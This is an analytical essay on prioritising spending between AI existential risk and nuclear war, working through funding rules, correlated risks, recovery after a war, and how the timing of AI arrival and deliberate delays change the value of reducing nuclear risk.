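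Alexandrie and Eden (2025), in *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, assume that every risk gets some funding and that each extra dollar spent on a risk reduces it by less than the one before. Under the best budget, the next dollar therefore does the same amount of good whichever risk the funder spends it on. If it did more good on one risk than on another, the funder could improve the budget by moving a dollar from the second to the first.

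### Ord's rule of proportional funding

In *The Precipice*, Ord proposes that the world divide its spending on reducing risks in proportion to how much each risk contributes to the total. This principle applies when the risks are equally tractable, or when nobody knows which is more tractable. It describes the ideal division of the world's total spending, and Ord advises individual funders to use their own money to bring actual spending closer to that ideal.

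The rule follows if returns are logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of spending on a risk reduces it by the same number of percentage points. Risks are "equally tractable" if this number is proportional to the size of the risk. The benefit of the next dollar is then proportional to the size of the risk divided by the amount already spent on it. This benefit is equal across risks only when spending is proportional to risk.

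In the running example, funding in proportion to the two risks' probabilities would put 25 dollars toward reducing AI risk for every dollar spent on reducing the risk of nuclear war. The product rule raises this to 33 to 1, the ratio of their odds. Ord's wording is consistent with this correction if a risk's "contribution" means the amount by which total risk would fall without it.

Other patterns of diminishing returns lead to very different budgets. If the benefit of the next dollar is inversely proportional to spending raised to the power η, the best ratio of AI spending to nuclear spending is 33^(1/η). Logarithmic returns correspond to η = 1.

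| η | Effect of doubling the spending on a risk | AI spending per dollar of nuclear spending | Nuclear share of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The next dollar does as much good as before | No nuclear spending | 0% |
| 0.5 | The next dollar does 29% less good | $1,089 | 0.1% |
| 1 | The next dollar does half as much good | $33 | 2.9% |
| 2 | The next dollar does a quarter as much good | $5.74 | 14.8% |

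Ord credits the rule to Owen Cotton-Barratt. In an essay on research priorities, written for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, Cotton-Barratt considers a problem that is solved once spending reaches some threshold, when nobody knows even roughly where the threshold lies. Suppose it could be anywhere from $1 million to $1 billion, with each doubling in that range equally likely to contain it. The range spans about ten doublings, so each doubling of spending adds about 10 percentage points to the chance of success, whether it is from $1 million to $2 million or from $500 million to $1 billion.

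The pattern changes once money has been spent without finding a solution. Each failure rules out the easier possibilities, and Cotton-Barratt's formula for the chance that the next dollar succeeds must account for this. In the example, that chance falls until spending reaches about $370 million. It then rises, because the solution must cost less than $1 billion and the range of possible costs shrinks as spending continues. The model also assumes that the problem needs solving only once. This could be true of a technical problem in AI safety, but preventing nuclear war takes continued effort for as long as the weapons exist.

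In a field with many separate problems, returns can be logarithmic even when the difficulty of each problem is known. Cotton-Barratt supposes that the problems vary in difficulty over several orders of magnitude, and that harder problems are not systematically more valuable. If people solve the easiest problems first, each doubling of total spending produces about the same benefit. The pattern can break down near the beginning or end of a field. *Part 4: The law of logarithmic returns* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) cites supporting data on drug approvals, industrial experience curves and past research progress, but none of the data are about existential risk.

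The same essay on fields of research includes a version of the proportional rule for cases where the benefits of solving each problem are known but the difficulties are not. Cotton-Barratt offers it as a conjecture and says there was no easy way to analyse it. The derivation from logarithmic returns is sounder, but it also requires equal tractability. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* argues that if returns are logarithmic, one problem is unlikely to be more than 100 times as tractable as another. Differences within that limit can still change the best split considerably. If nuclear risk were 33 times as tractable as AI risk, an even split would be best, and if it were 100 times as tractable, nuclear work should get about three-quarters of the money.

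Even if the world should split its spending, a small donor should usually support only one risk. Suppose the world should ideally spend 33 times as much on AI as on nuclear war, but spends only ten times as much. The next dollar should then go to AI. If the world spent fifty times as much on AI, the next dollar should go to nuclear war. Diminishing returns also matter for timing. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) argues for favouring risks that might come early, partly because more people will probably work on the later ones.

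### Uncertain estimates and shared programmes

The formula for the best division uses exact survival chances and addressabilities, which nobody has. In the linear model, a funder can use the average estimate of each chance and each addressability and still maximise the expected survival probability, as long as errors about one risk are unrelated to errors about the others. But it is a mistake to average the complacencies themselves. Suppose humanity has a 75% chance of surviving AI, and the budget is equally likely to take 0.2 or 1.8 percentage points off the AI risk. The average reduction is one point, which gives the correct complacency of 75. The complacencies in the two cases are 375 and about 42, and their average is 208. If the same budget could take one point off the nuclear risk, giving a complacency of 99, averaging the complacencies for AI would wrongly send all the money to nuclear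 work.

Errors matter more when a funder compares many risks and backs the one that looks worst. That risk probably ranks first partly because someone overestimated it, a problem statisticians call the optimizer's curse. *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* argues that this problem could enormously exaggerate existential threats when they are ranked. The linear model is especially vulnerable because it usually puts the whole budget on one risk. A funder can reduce the problem by moving the least reliable estimates towards more typical values before comparing the risks.

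Some spending also affects more than one risk. According to an EA Forum summary of Alexandrie and Eden's chapter, pandemic preparedness reduces the chances of mild, severe and extinction-level outbreaks together, so there is no separate budget for each. A funder can still use the product rule to compare such programmes by calculating each one's total effect on survival. In the running example, a programme that took 0.3 points off both the AI risk and the nuclear risk would raise survival by 0.52 points, compared with 0.495 points for one that took 0.5 points off the AI risk alone.

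A programme can also reduce one risk while increasing another. If the AI work that removed 0.5 points of AI risk also added 0.2 points of nuclear risk, it would raise survival by only 0.34 points. A treaty that cut nuclear risk by 0.6 points would do more, raising survival by 0.45 points. The ratio sᵢ/aᵢ gives the wrong ranking here because it includes only the effect of spending on the targeted risk.

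## What changes when one catastrophe makes another more or less likely?

Hostility between great powers could make both a nuclear war and a reckless race to build AI more likely. A war could also change how dangerous AI is when it arrives. In either case the two risks are not independent, so multiplying the chances of surviving each one doesn't give the chance of surviving both.

### How much can dependence matter?

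To make the effect easier to see, suppose the AI risk is still 25% but the nuclear risk is 10%. The chance of surviving AI is then 0.75, and the chance of surviving nuclear war is 0.9. If the risks are independent, the chance of surviving both is 0.675. If we don't know how the risks are related, we can conclude only that it lies between 0.65 and 0.75.

The exact figure depends on the overlap, the share of histories that adding the risks counts twice because either danger would have been enough on its own:

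survival probability = 1 − 0.25 − 0.10 + overlap

The overlap can't be less than zero or more than the smaller risk, 10%, so the chance of surviving both dangers is between 0.65 and 0.75. For any two dangers, the chance of surviving both is at most the lower of the two separate survival chances. It is at least their sum minus one, or zero if that is negative. Mathematicians call these limits the Fréchet bounds.

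| How the risks are related | Overlap | Survival probability | Gain from eliminating only the AI risk | Gain from eliminating only the nuclear risk | Gain from eliminating both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They never coincide | 0% | 65% | 25 points | 10 points | 35 points |
| Independent | 2.5% | 67.5% | 22.5 points | 7.5 points | 32.5 points |
| Nuclear war would cause a catastrophe only where AI would too | 10% | 75% | 15 points | 0 points | 25 points |

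In the bottom row, eliminating the nuclear risk alone gains nothing, because an AI catastrophe still occurs in every history where nuclear work prevents a war. This could happen if nuclear war occurs only in worlds too hostile to handle AI safely. Nuclear work still adds value alongside AI work, since eliminating both risks gains 10 points more than eliminating the AI risk alone. In the top row, each programme keeps its full value and the gains add exactly, as they do under Thorstad's assumption that two kinds of catastrophe never occur in the same century.

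In the running example, where the nuclear risk is 1%, the survival probability must lie between 74% and 75%, so dependence between the risks hardly changes it. But eliminating the nuclear risk could raise the survival probability by anywhere from 0 to 1 percentage point, compared with 0.75 points if the risks are independent.

### Ord's check, and risks with a common cause

Ord expects most pairs of existential risks to have some positive correlation. *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, a set of notes on his book, describes a way he suggests to test whether the correlation matters. An analyst assumes that the risks are independent, then fully correlated, then fully anticorrelated, and compares the conclusions.

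In the running example, eliminating the AI risk raises the probability of survival by 24.75 percentage points under independence, 24 under full correlation and 25 under full anticorrelation. Eliminating the risk of nuclear war raises it by 0.75, 0 and 1 points respectively. The AI risk is at least 25 times as important in each case, so ranking the two does not require knowing how they are correlated. *A Critique of The Precipice* remarks that high correlation makes the more probable risks count for disproportionately more, and in this example full correlation leaves the smaller risk with no separate contribution.

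A common cause is the simplest reason to expect positive correlation between risks. Suppose the great powers are equally likely to turn out cooperative or hostile. In a cooperative world the AI risk is 10% and the nuclear risk is zero, while in a hostile world they are 40% and 2%. The averages are the same 25% and 1% as before. The survival probability is 90% in the cooperative world and 0.6 × 0.98, or 58.8%, in the hostile one, for an average of 74.4%. Eliminating the nuclear risk would raise this average to 75%. That is a gain of 0.6 points, compared with 0.75 if the risks were independent, because nuclear catastrophes happen only in the hostile world, where the AI risk is also higher. Guaranteeing cooperation would raise the survival probability to 90%.

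Ord uses the term "existential risk factor" for a condition, such as great-power hostility, that makes other dangers worse even though it may be unlikely to end humanity's prospects by itself. He estimates that about a tenth of the existential risk over the next hundred years would disappear if the great powers were certain not to fight each other. He puts the total risk at about one in six, so great-power war accounts for more than a percentage point, more than most of the individual dangers in his book. He adds that a nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause, could leave humanity more vulnerable to other risks even if it was not an existential catastrophe.

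*Beyond Simple Existential Risk* criticizes researchers, including Ord, for treating existential risks as nearly independent and so asking which single one is biggest. This is a fair criticism of Ord's list of separate probabilities, but less fair of his discussion of risk factors. A list of independent dangers has no separate entry for a risk factor such as great-power war, so an analyst who works only from the list will overlook the people trying to keep the great powers at peace.

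### Why records of disasters would not settle the question

Even complete records of many civilisations would not show how their risks were related. Medical statisticians have the same problem, which they call competing risks, with patients who could die of any of several diseases. If a patient dies of heart disease at 60, statisticians can't learn when cancer would have killed that patient.

Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, gives each animal in an experiment a potential survival time for every disease, the age at which it would die if that disease were the only danger. The researcher sees only the shortest of these times and which disease it belongs to. Tsiatis proved that for any pattern of ages and causes of death the researcher records, there is a model with independent diseases that fits it perfectly. Infinitely many models in which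 the diseases depend on each other fit it equally well, so a good fit is not evidence that the diseases are independent.

If someone could watch a thousand civilisations, each with the risks in the running example, they would see an AI catastrophe happen first in 249, nuclear war happen first in 9, and 742 survive. They could not tell from these records how many of the 249 would have suffered a nuclear catastrophe if the AI catastrophe had not happened. The nuclear risk without AI is 0.9% if none of them would have, and 25.8% if all of them would have. Assuming independence gives 1%, but the records provide no evidence for that figure over the others.

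The error can be large even with perfect data. In Tsiatis's example, a researcher who wrongly assumed independence could calculate that 30% of the animals would live to age 4 (in arbitrary units) if the second disease were cured, when the true figure is 67%. Animals that resist one disease for longer tend to die sooner from the other. Those that have escaped the second disease are therefore unusually prone to the first, and the researcher mistakes their death rate for that of all the animals.

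Real diseases can be linked through their causes, as hostility links the two risks above. Statistical Horizons' *For causal analysis of competing risks* points out that a death from heart disease is informative about a person's risk of cancer if the two diseases share risk factors that the analysis omits. Heckman and Honoré (1989), in *The identifiability of the competing risks model*, worked out conditions under which information about how patients differ overcomes Tsiatis's result. Applying this to catastrophic risks would require a sample of civilisations, which nobody has.

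The theory also shows that forecasts can be ambiguous. "The risk from AI" could mean the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe if it were the only danger (25% in the product rule), or the chance that AI causes one before anything else does (24.9% among the thousand civilisations). Probabilities of the second kind add up exactly to the total risk, because only one danger can strike first. The difference is trivial here, but it grows with the size of the risks. If a forecaster doesn't say which kind they mean, readers can't tell whether to add the risks or multiply the chances of surviving each one.

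Tsiatis concluded that researchers need to study the biology. He quoted another statistician, who asked whether people with a certain heart disease are more likely to die of pneumonia. For AI and nuclear war, the equivalent question is whether a world that has been through a nuclear war is more likely to be ruined by AI.

### A war that most of humanity outlives

Suppose a nuclear war breaks out before anyone has built AI powerful enough to cause an existential catastrophe, and most people live through it. Three probabilities determine what the war does to humanity's long-run prospects. Let s₀ be the chance of surviving AI if there is no war, r the chance that civilisation recovers from the war, and s₁ the chance that a recovered civilisation survives AI. After the war humanity has to recover and then survive AI, so its chance is r × s₁. Preventing the war therefore changes long-run survival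 by

s₀ − r × s₁

Even the best-informed estimates of r are guesses. Nick Beckstead, writing for the charity evaluator GiveWell (2015), thought recovery from a global catastrophe considerably more likely than not, but stressed that no past event was severe enough to serve as a precedent. Ord's working assumption for several risks, including nuclear war, was that a collapse of civilisation is about ten times as likely as direct extinction and that the chance of recovery is 90%. Collapses without recovery then add about as much existential risk as direct extinction does, which roughly doubled his estimates.

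Ord expects rebuilding to be easier and faster the second time. One objection is that inherited designs would help the survivors only until they reached the old civilisation's level, and many of those designs depend on materials, such as cheap plastics, that might no longer be available. *How will a nuclear war end* raises the possibility that the fighting continues through a nuclear winter, which would make recovery harder.

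With s₀ = 0.75 and r = 0.9, the result depends on how dangerous AI is after the war.

| Chance of surviving AI after the war (s₁) | Long-run survival if the war happens | Change from preventing the war |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.675 | +0.075 |
| 0.6 | 0.54 | +0.21 |
| 0.85 | 0.765 | −0.015 |

In the first row, the risks are independent. If the chance of war is 10%, eliminating war raises the probability of survival by a tenth of 0.075, or 0.75 percentage points, as in the running example. At the same 10% chance, eliminating war raises the probability of survival by 2.1 points in the second row and lowers it by 0.15 points in the third.

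The formula splits into a direct and an indirect effect:

s₀ − r × s₁ = (1 − r) × s₀ + r × (s₀ − s₁)

The direct effect is the survival lost because civilisation may never recover, which is 0.075 in every row. The indirect effect comes from the change in AI risk and is zero, +0.135 and −0.09 across the rows. The more confident someone is in recovery, the more the indirect effect matters. If r were 0.99, the direct effect would be only 0.0075, so a war that lowered the chance of surviving AI by one percentage point would do more harm through AI than through failed recovery.

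Ord's check would not have found this, because it varies how often the two catastrophes coincide but assumes that removing one leaves the other's probability unchanged. When the war carries a 10% chance of permanent collapse, the check's three assumptions about correlation put the gain from preventing the war between 0 and 0.10, and both +0.21 and −0.015 fall outside that range. Ord's working assumption about collapse has the same gap. As he acknowledged, it leaves out nuclear war's role as a risk factor, including the harm that the threat of war does even if no war follows.

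### Would a war make AI more or less dangerous?

Much of the argument that one catastrophe makes another more likely concerns trust. Countries that had recently fought a nuclear war would struggle to agree on limits for AI, and each might accept a greater chance of disaster to avoid falling behind. MacAskill expects the culture after a catastrophe to be less cooperative, less trusting and less open-minded. Beckstead worried that a catastrophe could damage the institutions behind scientific and social progress and upset a fairly favourable balance of power, leaving humanity exposed to other dangers for longer. Ruhl (2023), in *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk*, asks whether nuclear war would hasten the unsafe deployment of risky new technologies, but lists this among many questions that nobody can yet answer.

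A commenter on the EA Forum post *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated* argues that most of the existential risk from nuclear weapons is indirect. A war between Russia and NATO could wreck Western economies and their chip supply, leaving China to dominate the development of advanced AI. The commenter thinks this would greatly raise the chance of permanent totalitarian rule, which would lower s₁.

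The post's author replied that there is little research on how much it matters which country builds powerful AI, or on how likely such a regime is to become permanent. The author also would not be surprised if the chance of a nuclear war leading to this outcome within the century were below one in 100 million. Since the author puts the chance of nuclear war at about 1% a year, this would mean that fewer than one nuclear war in roughly 50 million ends that way. The lack of research is a good reason for uncertainty, but it can't justify so much confidence that a nuclear war wouldn't lead to this outcome.

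*Would democracy and good values recover after civilisational collapse*, another EA Forum post, argues that MacAskill and Beckstead are too pessimistic. The author thinks democracies would probably survive a nuclear winter better than other countries. A survey of 74 past civilisations, compiled with the AI model Claude, found about four independent origins of democracy. The author considers this weak evidence that democracy might emerge again if existing democracies fell, and remains unsure whether values would be better or worse after recovery. Even if values would eventually recover, AI built during a bad period could make that period's values permanent.

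The argument that a war would make AI less dangerous rests mainly on delay. A war that destroyed chip factories and data centres would postpone advanced AI, and people might use the time to learn how to control it, though a deliberate slowdown could provide that time without a war. Survivors might also take the next dangerous technology more seriously, and power might pass to countries that had stayed out of the fighting. But delay makes AI safer only if safety research, and the institutions that would act on it, recover faster than the ability to build AI. A war that killed the researchers but left their published methods intact could make AI more dangerous.

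AI can also cause war, which makes the effect of war harder to measure. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* describes how a country pulling ahead in AI might be unable to promise credibly that it won't disempower its rivals, who may then choose to fight. If wars tend to start this way, they tend to happen in worlds where AI was already unusually dangerous. Suppose the chance of surviving AI in those worlds is 0.6 whether or not the war happens. The chance of surviving both the war and AI is then 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.54. Subtracting this from the average of 0.75 would suggest that preventing the war gains 0.21, but the same world at peace has a survival chance of only 0.6, so the actual gain is 0.06. An estimate of s₀ should therefore describe the worlds in which the war would otherwise have happened.

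### What the negative case leaves out

Preventing the war lowers the chance of survival only if s₁ exceeds s₀/r, which is 0.75/0.9, or about 0.833. The war would have to cut the AI risk from 25% to below about 16.7%, a relative reduction of more than a third. If the chance of recovery were below 75%, even eliminating the AI risk would not make up for the failed recoveries.

Being unsure of the direction of the effect doesn't make the two directions cancel out. If s₁ is equally likely to be 0.6 or 0.85, its average is 0.725, and preventing the war raises survival by 0.0975. Anyone relying on the negative case has to believe that war would make AI much safer on average, not merely that it might.

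The figure of 0.85 also includes no danger except AI. Rebuilding civilisation leaves more time for engineered pandemics, further wars and natural disasters to occur. If the delay adds a 2% risk from these, the chance of surviving both the delay and AI falls from 0.85 to 0.833, and the disadvantage of preventing the war disappears. A civilisation could also survive both the war and AI but have crueller institutions than it would otherwise have had, a loss that the survival probability doesn't measure.

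Above all, the formula leaves out the people who die in the war. The post on democracy describes a scenario in which a nuclear winter quickly reduces the world's population to below one billion, which means more than seven billion deaths. If survival secured only one more century containing ten billion lives, the extra 1.5 percentage points would add 150 million lives in expectation, a small fraction of the number who die. On Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ future lives, they would add 150 trillion, far more than the number who die. Counting the dead therefore doesn't refute the negative case for someone who accepts Bostrom's figure and simply adds up lives. The case is weaker on the 1.5 percentage points themselves, because they depend on s₁, which nobody can estimate to within a few points.

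The deaths a nuclear war would cause are also a reason to prevent it, whatever the value of s₁. The commenter who thinks most of the existential risk from nuclear weapons is indirect also expects that any measure powerful enough to stand out for its benefit to future generations would save an enormous number of people alive today. The commenter adds that someone who cares about both groups should be willing to pay for such a measure mostly to save the people alive today.

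## How does the timing of AI change the value of reducing nuclear risk?

A nuclear war could break out in any year while large arsenals exist, but most of the risk from AI may come in one short period, when systems far more capable than people first appear. The simplest model leaves out this difference because it assigns each risk a single probability for the whole period to 2100. If the period of high AI risk comes soon and goes well, AI might also end the danger of nuclear war, in which case a treaty designed to last until 2100 would reduce that danger for only a few years.

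### State risks and transition risks

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished state risks from transition risks, which he called step risks. A state risk builds up for as long as a condition lasts, while a transition risk arises once, in passing from one condition to another. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives asteroids as an example of a state risk. A strike by 2030 is more likely than a strike by 2029 because there is one more year in which it could happen. This accumulation is a reason to end state risks early. Whether it is better to hurry or postpone a transition depends on what people would do with the extra time.

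Nuclear war is a state risk, since each additional year with thousands of warheads adds another chance for a crisis to go wrong. AI is closer to a transition risk. Humanity builds superintelligence (AI much more capable than the best human minds in nearly every field) and either keeps or loses control of its future.

### The arrival-time model

Let h be the nuclear hazard rate, T the number of years until AI arrives, and pₐ the chance that its arrival causes an existential catastrophe. Assume for now that if humanity survives the transition, the nuclear danger ends. The chance of getting through T years without a nuclear catastrophe is e^(−hT), so

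survival probability = e^(−hT) × (1 − pₐ)

In the running example, h is about 0.0136% a year. If AI arrives at the end of 2100, T is 74 and the survival probability is 74.25%, as before. If AI arrives in 7 years, at the end of 2033, the nuclear risk over those years is 0.095% and the survival probability is 74.93%.

Suppose a treaty permanently halves h. With 74 years to go, this raises the survival probability by 0.374 percentage points, almost the same as halving the 1% risk. With 7 years to go, the increase is 0.036 percentage points, about a tenth as large, because the treaty has about a tenth as long to reduce the risk.

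The discount from early arrival is much larger than the one from the product rule. If AI neither posed a danger nor ended the nuclear danger, the treaty would gain 0.499 points. The 25% chance that AI causes a catastrophe reduces that gain by a quarter, and early arrival reduces the remainder by nine-tenths, leaving about 7% of the original gain. This larger discount applies even if AI is safe. Someone who expects AI to arrive in 2033 and is sure it will be safe should still value a permanent cut in the nuclear hazard at a tenth of what it would be worth if AI arrived in 2100.

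Short-lived measures keep much more of their value than permanent ones if AI arrives soon. If better communication between nuclear powers halved the hazard for the next seven years and then stopped working, it would gain about 0.036 points whether AI arrived in 2033 or in 2100. A permanent treaty that took five years to negotiate would protect humanity for only two of the seven years before AI arrived in 2033. Anyone who expects AI soon should therefore favour nuclear work that takes effect quickly, even if the effect won't last.

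The model also assumes a constant hazard, although rivalry over AI could make the last years before its arrival unusually dangerous. If the hazard tripled for the final two of the seven years, humanity would face as much risk as in 11 years at today's rate, and halving the hazard would gain about 0.056 points. That is still less than a sixth of the gain if AI arrives in 2100.

### If the nuclear danger outlasts AI

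All of this depends on AI ending the nuclear danger. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) suggests that an aligned superintelligence, one that does what its developers intend, could help countries coordinate to avoid war. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) makes the stronger assumption that it could eliminate every further existential risk. Whether AI would bring lasting safety is disputed, so the case where it removes only part of the danger also matters.

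The table assumes that AI arrives in 7 years and that the treaty halves the nuclear hazard both before and after AI arrives. The middle column expresses the whole period to 2100 as an equivalent number of years at today's hazard rate.

| Nuclear hazard after AI arrives | Equivalent years of exposure by 2100 | Gain from halving the hazard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 0.036 points |
| A tenth of today's | 13.7 | 0.070 points |
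| Half of today's | 40.5 | 0.205 points |
| The same as today's | 74 | 0.374 points |
| Twice today's | 141 | 0.708 points |

If AI leaves the nuclear hazard unchanged, the chance of avoiding nuclear catastrophe until 2100 is e^(−74h) whenever AI arrives, and the only reduction in the treaty's value is the 25% discount from the product rule. If AI makes nuclear war more likely, for example by helping one country find another's missile submarines, the treaty is more valuable when AI arrives early.

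Uncertainty about what AI will do has nearly the same effect as a partial reduction. Someone who thinks AI is equally likely to end the nuclear danger or to leave it unchanged should expect the treaty to add about 0.205 points, as in the third row. A treaty is therefore worth only a tenth as much to people who are nearly certain that AI will end the danger.

### When do forecasters expect AI to arrive?

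The seven-year figure is close to current forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), though forecasters define the term differently. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and existential risk answered a survey that defined AGI as AI able to fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than people could do them, whether or not employers had adopted it. The median respondent gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2030 and 50% by 2033. These dates may be too early, because people who think AGI is far away are less likely to make a career of AI safety.

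Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has a less demanding definition. His "minimal AGI" is an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. In an interview, he put the chance of minimal AGI by 2028 at 50% and expected full AGI, which would also match exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, to follow three to six years later (The Decoder, *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*). Demis Hassabis, another DeepMind co-founder, expects AGI, which he defines as human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, within two to three years (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*).

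AGI forecasts have changed a lot in a few years. Most of the forecasts McAleese collected in 2022 gave a 50% chance of AGI, or something like it, by about 2040.

None of these forecasts is for T, the date on which the nuclear danger ends in the model. An AI that can do most office work would not eliminate nuclear weapons. A 2014 survey that McAleese cites gives an idea of how long the danger might last after AGI arrives. Its median respondent gave a 10% chance of superintelligence within two years of human-level AI, and a 75% chance within thirty. If AGI arrives at the end of 2033 and the nuclear danger ends ten years later, the treaty's benefit is 0.086 points, more than twice the figure for seven years.

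A median date also doesn't show how late AI might arrive, which matters most here. Because h is so small, the gain from the treaty is almost exactly proportional to the average value of T. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the danger ends in 7 years and a 10% chance that it lasts for 74. The median is still 7 years, but the average is 13.7, so the treaty is worth nearly twice as much as it would be if the danger were certain to end in 7 years. A forecaster who is confident about the median but unsure about the tail therefore can't estimate the value of nuclear work to within a factor of two.

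### What a delay costs

If AI would end the nuclear danger, delaying AI prolongs it. A delay of D years multiplies the chance of reaching the transition by e^(−hD). Suppose that people use the time to lower the AI risk by Δ. The delay breaks even when

e^(−hD) × (1 − pₐ + Δ) = 1 − pₐ

Solving for Δ gives

Δ = (1 − pₐ) × (e^(hD) − 1) ≈ (1 − pₐ) × h × D

With an AI risk of 25%, a ten-year delay is worthwhile by this measure if it lowers that risk by more than 0.75 × 0.0136% × 10, or about 0.1 percentage points. It would be enough if ten more years of safety research took the risk from 25% to 24.8%. The date AI would otherwise have arrived makes no difference. The factor of 0.75 is again the product-rule discount, so the more dangerous AI is, the less a delay has to reduce the risk.

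In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, proposes much shorter waits. He suggests legislation requiring developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. A 90-day delay breaks even if it lowers the AI risk by about 0.0025 percentage points, or 1 in 40,000. Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days, which breaks even at about 0.0004 percentage points.

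Such waits could add up. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of Anthropic's models might take it to a critical level of capability. Six waits of 90 days would delay AI by at most a year and a half, and would have to lower the AI risk by about 0.015 points in total to offset the added nuclear risk. Häggström objects that 14 days is far too short to do much good. The calculation is compatible with this objection, since it shows only that the extra exposure to nuclear war is no reason to refuse the wait.

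The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, wants to postpone superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Compared with an arrival at the end of 2033, that would add about six years of nuclear hazard, which a cut of 0.06 points in the AI risk would offset. Writing for the group in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that many years of slowdown are needed to make the AI risk very small. Amodei rejects a pause for reasons unrelated to how long nuclear arsenals would remain a threat: authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, AI could bring great benefits, and he thinks companies can build it safely.

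A delay could also change h itself. If disputes over enforcing a ten-year delay tripled the nuclear hazard during the delay, the break-even would rise to about 0.3 points. An agreement that eased tensions would lower it. A delay also makes nuclear work more valuable. If superintelligence came at the end of 2039 instead of 2033, the treaty that permanently halves the nuclear hazard would gain 0.066 points instead of 0.036. People who think the campaign to slow AI will succeed therefore have more reason to fund nuclear work.

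### How long would it be worth waiting?

The break-even shows whether a given delay is worthwhile. To find the best delay, we also need to know how fast the AI risk falls while people wait.

McAleese guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of research would lower that chance by one percentage point. McAleese put the combined annual risk from all state risks, including asteroids, climate change and nuclear war, at 0.003%. The nuclear part came from Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 per century, about a fourteenth of the hazard in the running example. On these numbers, a year's delay removes about 300 times as much risk as it adds, and McAleese concluded that humanity could wait a thousand years without much state risk building up. At the running example's hazard rate, the nuclear risk over a thousand years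 would be nearly 13%. On McAleese's guess about research, nearly all the benefit of waiting would come in the first fifty years.

According to McAleese, speeding up AI would be worthwhile if other dangers added more than about 1% risk a year, because they would then outweigh the benefit of another year's research. With an AI risk of 50%, the product rule raises this threshold to about 2% a year, because the other dangers count for only half as much.

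Other new technologies are a stronger reason to develop AI sooner than nuclear war is. McAleese combined Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics and other man-made dangers into a risk of about 8% this century. Many of these are also transition risks, and an aligned superintelligence that arrived first might help humanity face them. If a delay exposed humanity to the whole 8% before AI arrived, it would have to lower AI risk by 6.5 percentage points to break even in the running example, compared with 0.1 points for ten years of nuclear risk.

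Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, derives a general rule. Humanity should wait as long as its chance of surviving the transition is growing faster, in relative terms, than the background hazard. Suppose that safety work cuts the AI risk by a tenth each year. Starting from 25%, a year's wait raises the chance of surviving AI from 75% to 77.5%, a relative gain of 3.3%, which is far more than a nuclear hazard of 0.0136%. But as the AI risk shrinks, so does the gain. If the risk falls at a continuous rate λ (0.105 a year for a tenth each year), the time to stop waiting comes when

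pₐ = h / (λ + h)

| Annual hazard that AI would end | AI risk at which to stop waiting | Length of wait, starting from 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0136% (nuclear war in the running example) | 0.13% | 50 years |
| 0.1% (Binder's illustrative background rate) | 0.9% | 31 years |
| 1% (a government that fears for its own survival) | 8.7% | 10 years |
| 2.5% (ordinary mortality of people now alive) | 19% | Under 3 years |

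The third row reflects Binder's worry that a government that feels threatened by nuclear war will accept a much larger risk from AI, because it cares about its own destruction, which is much more likely than human extinction. Publishing a safety technique that cut the AI risk from 12% to 8% could then lead that government to launch AI when humanity as a whole would do better to wait.

The last row corresponds to Bostrom's 2026 paper, which considers only the interests of people who are already alive. They have about 40 years left on average, and Bostrom supposes that superintelligence could cure ageing and extend this to about 1,400 years. On those assumptions, launching superintelligence at once raises their life expectancy, compared with never launching it, unless the chance that it kills everyone exceeds 97%. Waiting is often better still, but usually for less than ten years. Counting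 future generations, a long-standing concern of Bostrom's, would lead to a very different answer, but the paper leaves that analysis to later work. The gap between 50 years and 3 comes almost entirely from whose deaths count against waiting, since ordinary mortality is about 180 times the nuclear hazard.

Bostrom's book judges the state risks of a world without advanced AI to be low compared with the risk from AI. *Superintelligence 27*, a post from an online reading group on the book, gives an objection from Kenzi Amodei. We see no alien civilisations, so something seems to stop life from spreading visibly through space. It is probably not AI takeover, since an AI that had displaced its makers could spread just as visibly, so perhaps most civilisations succumb to an earlier danger. If so, h is much higher than it looks and long delays to AI are a mistake. But the obstacle could equally lie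 in our past, such as at the origin of life, and a commenter on the post pointed out that an AI might destroy a civilisation without leaving its planet. The argument is a reason to doubt very small estimates of h, but it gives no particular reason to think nuclear war is the danger they leave out.

### When AI is dangerous while people wait

In the models above, waiting increases exposure only to dangers other than AI. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) adds a state risk from AI itself, in which running a powerful system carries some hazard every month. Each gain in capability carries a further hazard. Slowing down spreads the same gains over more months, which increases the total hazard from running the system and leaves the hazard from capability gains unchanged. A slowdown therefore helps only if safety research makes progress in the meantime. *Existential Risk and Growth*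 (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) applies the same distinction between the two kinds of hazard to technological progress in general.

Gan's numerical scenario follows judgments by the AI Futures Project. AI takes 18 months to go from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at virtually everything, with a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. A year's pause at the start lowers this to 40%, but Gan assumed that improvement by choosing the productivity of safety research to produce it. The hazard added by the pause is more informative. Running the existing AI for the extra year adds 0.018 to the cumulative hazard, about 130 times what nuclear war adds in a year in the running example.

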